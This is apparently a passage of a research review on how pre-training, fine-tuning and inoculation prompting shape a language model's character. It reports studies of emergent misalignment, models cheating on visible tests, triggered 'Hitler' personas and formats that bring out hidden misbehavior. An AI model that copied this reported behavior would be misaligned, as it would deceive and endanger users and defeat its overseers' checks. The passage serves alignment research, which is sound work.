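All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, so the examples did not leave it with a lasting bad character. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model whose training text contained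 more of it.

Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training). The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

The documents described AI systems in general, so their effect resembles that of a stereotype. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes building a single chosen character into the pre-training text instead. It argues that post-training otherwise assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's characters, which may give it values nobody intended.

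Developers can also train a chosen character into a finished model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this partly with text in which the model reflects on itself. They report that the resulting character withstood prompts designed to break it better than characters created by a system prompt or by steering, though the three methods differ in how they create the character as well as where they put it.

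### How a narrow habit becomes a broad character

A model can also pick up a character from examples of behavior, without being given a description of it. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

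*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% were on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Two comparisons helped to show what caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user requested it for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

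Marks and colleagues' explanation is that training on code with secret security holes makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would put them in other people's code. Such a person is probably malicious, and malicious people do other harmful things. They cite a study in which OpenAI researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that controlled much of the misalignment. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

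The simulator formula gives a rough idea of how this could work. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the character is well-meaning and a 1% chance that it is malicious, and that a well-meaning character would write a security hole unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One such answer then lowers the probability that the character is well-meaning to 66%, and a second lowers it to 4%. If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would comply 90% of the time, the answer wouldn't be evidence for either character, and the probability would stay at 99%.

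But by this calculation, the model should assign a probability of essentially 1 to being malicious after 6,000 examples, yet it gave acceptable answers to most questions. Either training changes a model far less than the formula implies, or the model learns to be malicious mainly in some situations. Later experiments support the second explanation.

### Old bird names and out-of-tune recorders

Emergent misalignment is only a moderate test of whether unrelated traits come along with a label or habit, because people also expect a saboteur to be unpleasant in other ways. A much better test is the model that learned archaic bird names and then gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. Neither trying to live up to a reputation for old-fashioned bird names nor obeying an implied command about birds would change the number of states.

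The result fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that the Assistant has become someone living in the 19th century. It also fits a simpler explanation, that training selects a kind of text rather than a kind of person. Old bird names and old facts about the United States both appear in old books, so a model could write like an old reference book without representing its author.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The researchers put all 90 in an unusual format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model still called itself ChatGPT and behaved well in the ordinary format, but in the unusual format it often said its name was Hitler and became more broadly misaligned. An answer about Wagner is harmless in itself, so the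 model must have picked up what the answers had in common.

It is harder to tell what the model learned in an experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. Popular tastes didn't have this effect. They suggest that the model perceives malice in the unpopular answers. It may also be that people who announce such tastes online are often trying to provoke someone, so the model associates the tastes with hostility. Both explanations came after the result, so neither is well supported without a count of how often odd tastes and hostility occur together in the training text.

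These experiments trained models on conduct or facts, not on labels such as "you are honest". They show that a model's traits can change together, so training on a label could also change several traits at once, but they don't show that it would change the same ones.

### The same answers with a different prompt

If a habit spreads because of what it implies about the speaker, changing the implication should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers who have to train on flawed examples add a prompt telling the model to produce the flaw, then leave the prompt out when people use the model.

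Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. They also trained a model on insecure code, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. That model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. A placebo prompt that discussed coding without mentioning any flaw didn't reduce misaligned answers.

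In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added explicit requests for unwanted behavior to training prompts. In one of their four experiments, the training answers cheated on programming tasks by returning only the result that a visible test expected. When the training prompts asked for code that passed that test and failed on other inputs, the model cheated less once the request was removed. The method also reduced rude replies, reliance on a false rule about restaurant reviews, and flattery of users who made arithmetic mistakes. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training generally prevented more of it afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

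Small changes in wording could weaken the method. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective against flattery. The educational version of insecure code doesn't always protect a model. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf found misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on ordinary insecure code, the reverse of the original result.

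It is possible to explain inoculation without any reference to character. Training raises the probability of the example answers, and it has less to do if a prompt has already made them likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Leaving out constants, the change that training has to make for an answer y to a question x is

log q(y | x) − log π(y | x, prompt)

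Here q is the probability of the answer in the training data and π is its probability under the model before training. Suppose q is 1. If the model gives the answer 1% of the time with a neutral prompt, the gap is about 4.6. If an inoculation prompt raises that to 50%, the gap is about 0.7, so training needs to change the model much less. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a less surprising answer puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere.

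One result doesn't quite fit this: Wichers and colleagues' prompts worked as inoculation on the base model Qwen 2 even though none of them made it cheat before training. The model may have learned early in training that the request and the cheating went together, and then treated the request as a condition for cheating.

### Chosen acts, ordered acts and acts done under a label

People also draw weaker conclusions about themselves when they have an outside reason to act, such as the $20 in the 1959 experiment or Burger and Caldwell's payment for signing a petition. Choice appeared to affect GPT-4o's view of Putin in a similar way. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully.

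A model could resemble people in this way without sharing their motive. Observers with no self-image to protect, such as the readers of essays on Castro in Jones and Harris's study, make the same allowance, and a model could have learned it from human text.

Three details of the inoculation experiments suggest that the likeness goes no further than this. The method works for writing in Spanish or in capital letters, which is unlikely to threaten anyone's belief that they are decent. It works on Qwen 2, a base model not yet trained to be the Assistant. It also works when the prompt gives the model a label instead of an order. Telling people that they are evil gives them no excuse for doing harm, and according to the motive account, it should make it easier for them to see the harm as part of who they are. In the model, the evil label kept the training from making its ordinary behavior evil.

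In Kraut's experiment, the label apparently made a donor's gift seem to reveal more about the donor, whereas a label during training made the model's conduct reveal less about how it behaves without the label. The comparison is imperfect because Kraut's donors presumably remembered the label, while researchers delete the model's label before testing it. If they leave it in, the bad behavior returns.

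To compare people and models fairly, an experiment would need to separate the effect of an order from the effect of a label. One model would learn to write insecure code after "Write insecure code", another after "You are malicious", and a third after a statement that it had freely chosen to do so. If the model has something like a commitment to its choices, what the third model learns should spread the furthest, even when all three prompts make the code equally likely. If the likelihoods differed, the formula above could explain any difference in spread.

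### When a good label brings out bad behavior

Inoculated models can give misaligned answers under new labels that sound harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and then tried other system prompts. The models gave misaligned answers when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" or "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

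None of the explanations of labeling predicts that calling a model honest will make it behave worse. A model with a self-image might resist the label, a simulator should become at least slightly more honest, and an obedient model should comply. The simplest explanation for the worse behavior is that training taught the model to misbehave after a certain kind of opening, and "You are a direct, honest assistant" has nearly the same form as the training prompt, despite its opposite meaning.

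Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with the Hitler facts. They inoculated models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, these models almost never said that their name was Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models said so nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led them to give that name. All these tests used the unusual answer format from the training data. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

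*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked certain training contexts as exceptional. Putting the word in a later prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Negating the prompt often did not prevent the increase.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal states that different prompts produced. The closer a prompt's state was to the state in training, the more of the suppressed behavior it brought back. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly argues that a behavior's spread depends on how the character evoked by the training context relates to the model's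 default character.

Training the model on its own answers reduces misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that called for them. When the training answers were the model's own, an opposite prompt no longer caused any misalignment, and the original prompt caused it 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model.

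### How well trained labels survive more training

A developer who finds that a model has acquired a bad character can train it again on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The retrained models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the situation most likely to bring out the bad character, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so retraining had made the bad character very rare but had not quite removed it.

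Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training mostly hid the problem. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o looked well behaved on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. In another mixture, the assistant gave poisonous recipes for fish and harmless recipes for everything else. A model trained on it gave a normal answer to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These models kept both characters and switched between them on small cues, whereas a person whom others had called both kind and cruel might settle on a self-image somewhere in between.

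*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks. Standard training made it behave safely in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers removed the misalignment by training the model on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. So the way a behavior is described can change what it implies about a model's character, much as an excuse can for a person.

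The evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of good labels lasts through later training. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AI survived both post-training and further training on harmless material. But it didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when they were later trained on narrowly harmful examples.

Berglund and colleagues found that later training can make a model apply a described behavior beyond the chatbot it was described for. They rewarded small models for positive film reviews, and ten times as much for writing in German. A model that had read about Pangolin quickly learned to write in German, and did so in 88% of its answers after 500 steps. An otherwise similar model that hadn't read about Pangolin never learned to. The description led the first model to try German, and by the end the reward had made it tend to use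 German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

Alfano's self-fulfilling prophecy suggests that a trait could strengthen itself, because each act that fits the label makes the next more likely. Training rarely has this effect on models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly persisted or faded when models were trained repeatedly on synthetic data expressing them. The main exception was repeated training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where traits could grow, but restarting from the base model each time prevented this.

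A model's capacity to play a character seems to last longer than its tendency to do so. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from early versions of the open model OLMo 3. Steering along those directions still brought out the traits after pre-training and all stages of post-training, even though later training had changed which traits the model normally showed.

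### Explanations without characters

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil character is unnecessary. Before training a model on harmful examples, they measured how close its internal activity on each of hundreds of test questions was to its activity on those examples. The closer the question, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, so single answers are less predictable than the figure suggests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

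The format of the training examples also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If the model had only inferred a malicious character, the format should have mattered less, because someone who gives dangerous advice is just as malicious when writing it as code. But most test questions ask for advice in plain language, so they are more similar to the plain-language training examples.

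Li and colleagues also compared trained models with models that were only prompted to be evil. The prompted models' harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. That conclusion is premature, because the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. A model can also adopt a character only in certain situations, as with the model that turned nasty on fishing trips. And the distances come from the model's own internal activity, which may include a representation of who would say such a thing.

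Similarity predicts where a model's behavior will change but not what the new behavior will be. A question about the number of American states may well resemble a question about birds, since both ask for facts. That could explain why the answer changed, but not why it changed to 38. To explain the number, we need something that connects the bird names to a historical period, whether a character or a kind of document.

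*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the harmful answers to narrow training eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion could explain why a model stops refusing dangerous requests, but it doesn't easily explain the bird-name result, because models don't learn how many states there are from safety training. It also doesn't easily explain why, in some models, the reason for writing insecure code matters.

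Nadaf tested whether broad misalignment comes from inference about a speaker or is an accidental by-product of training. He gave a Qwen model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in the network's internal activity. Since the text was the same, the difference came from the label. He then trained the model on bad advice while continuously removing the component of its activity that matched this difference. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the component to the original model, with no training on bad advice, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

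This is the most direct evidence that a label in a prompt and a character acquired in training work through some of the same mechanisms. But removing the component during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all. Removing the component after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The experiment also used a single model that had already been post-trained, so it can't show whether the component came from characters in the pre-training text.
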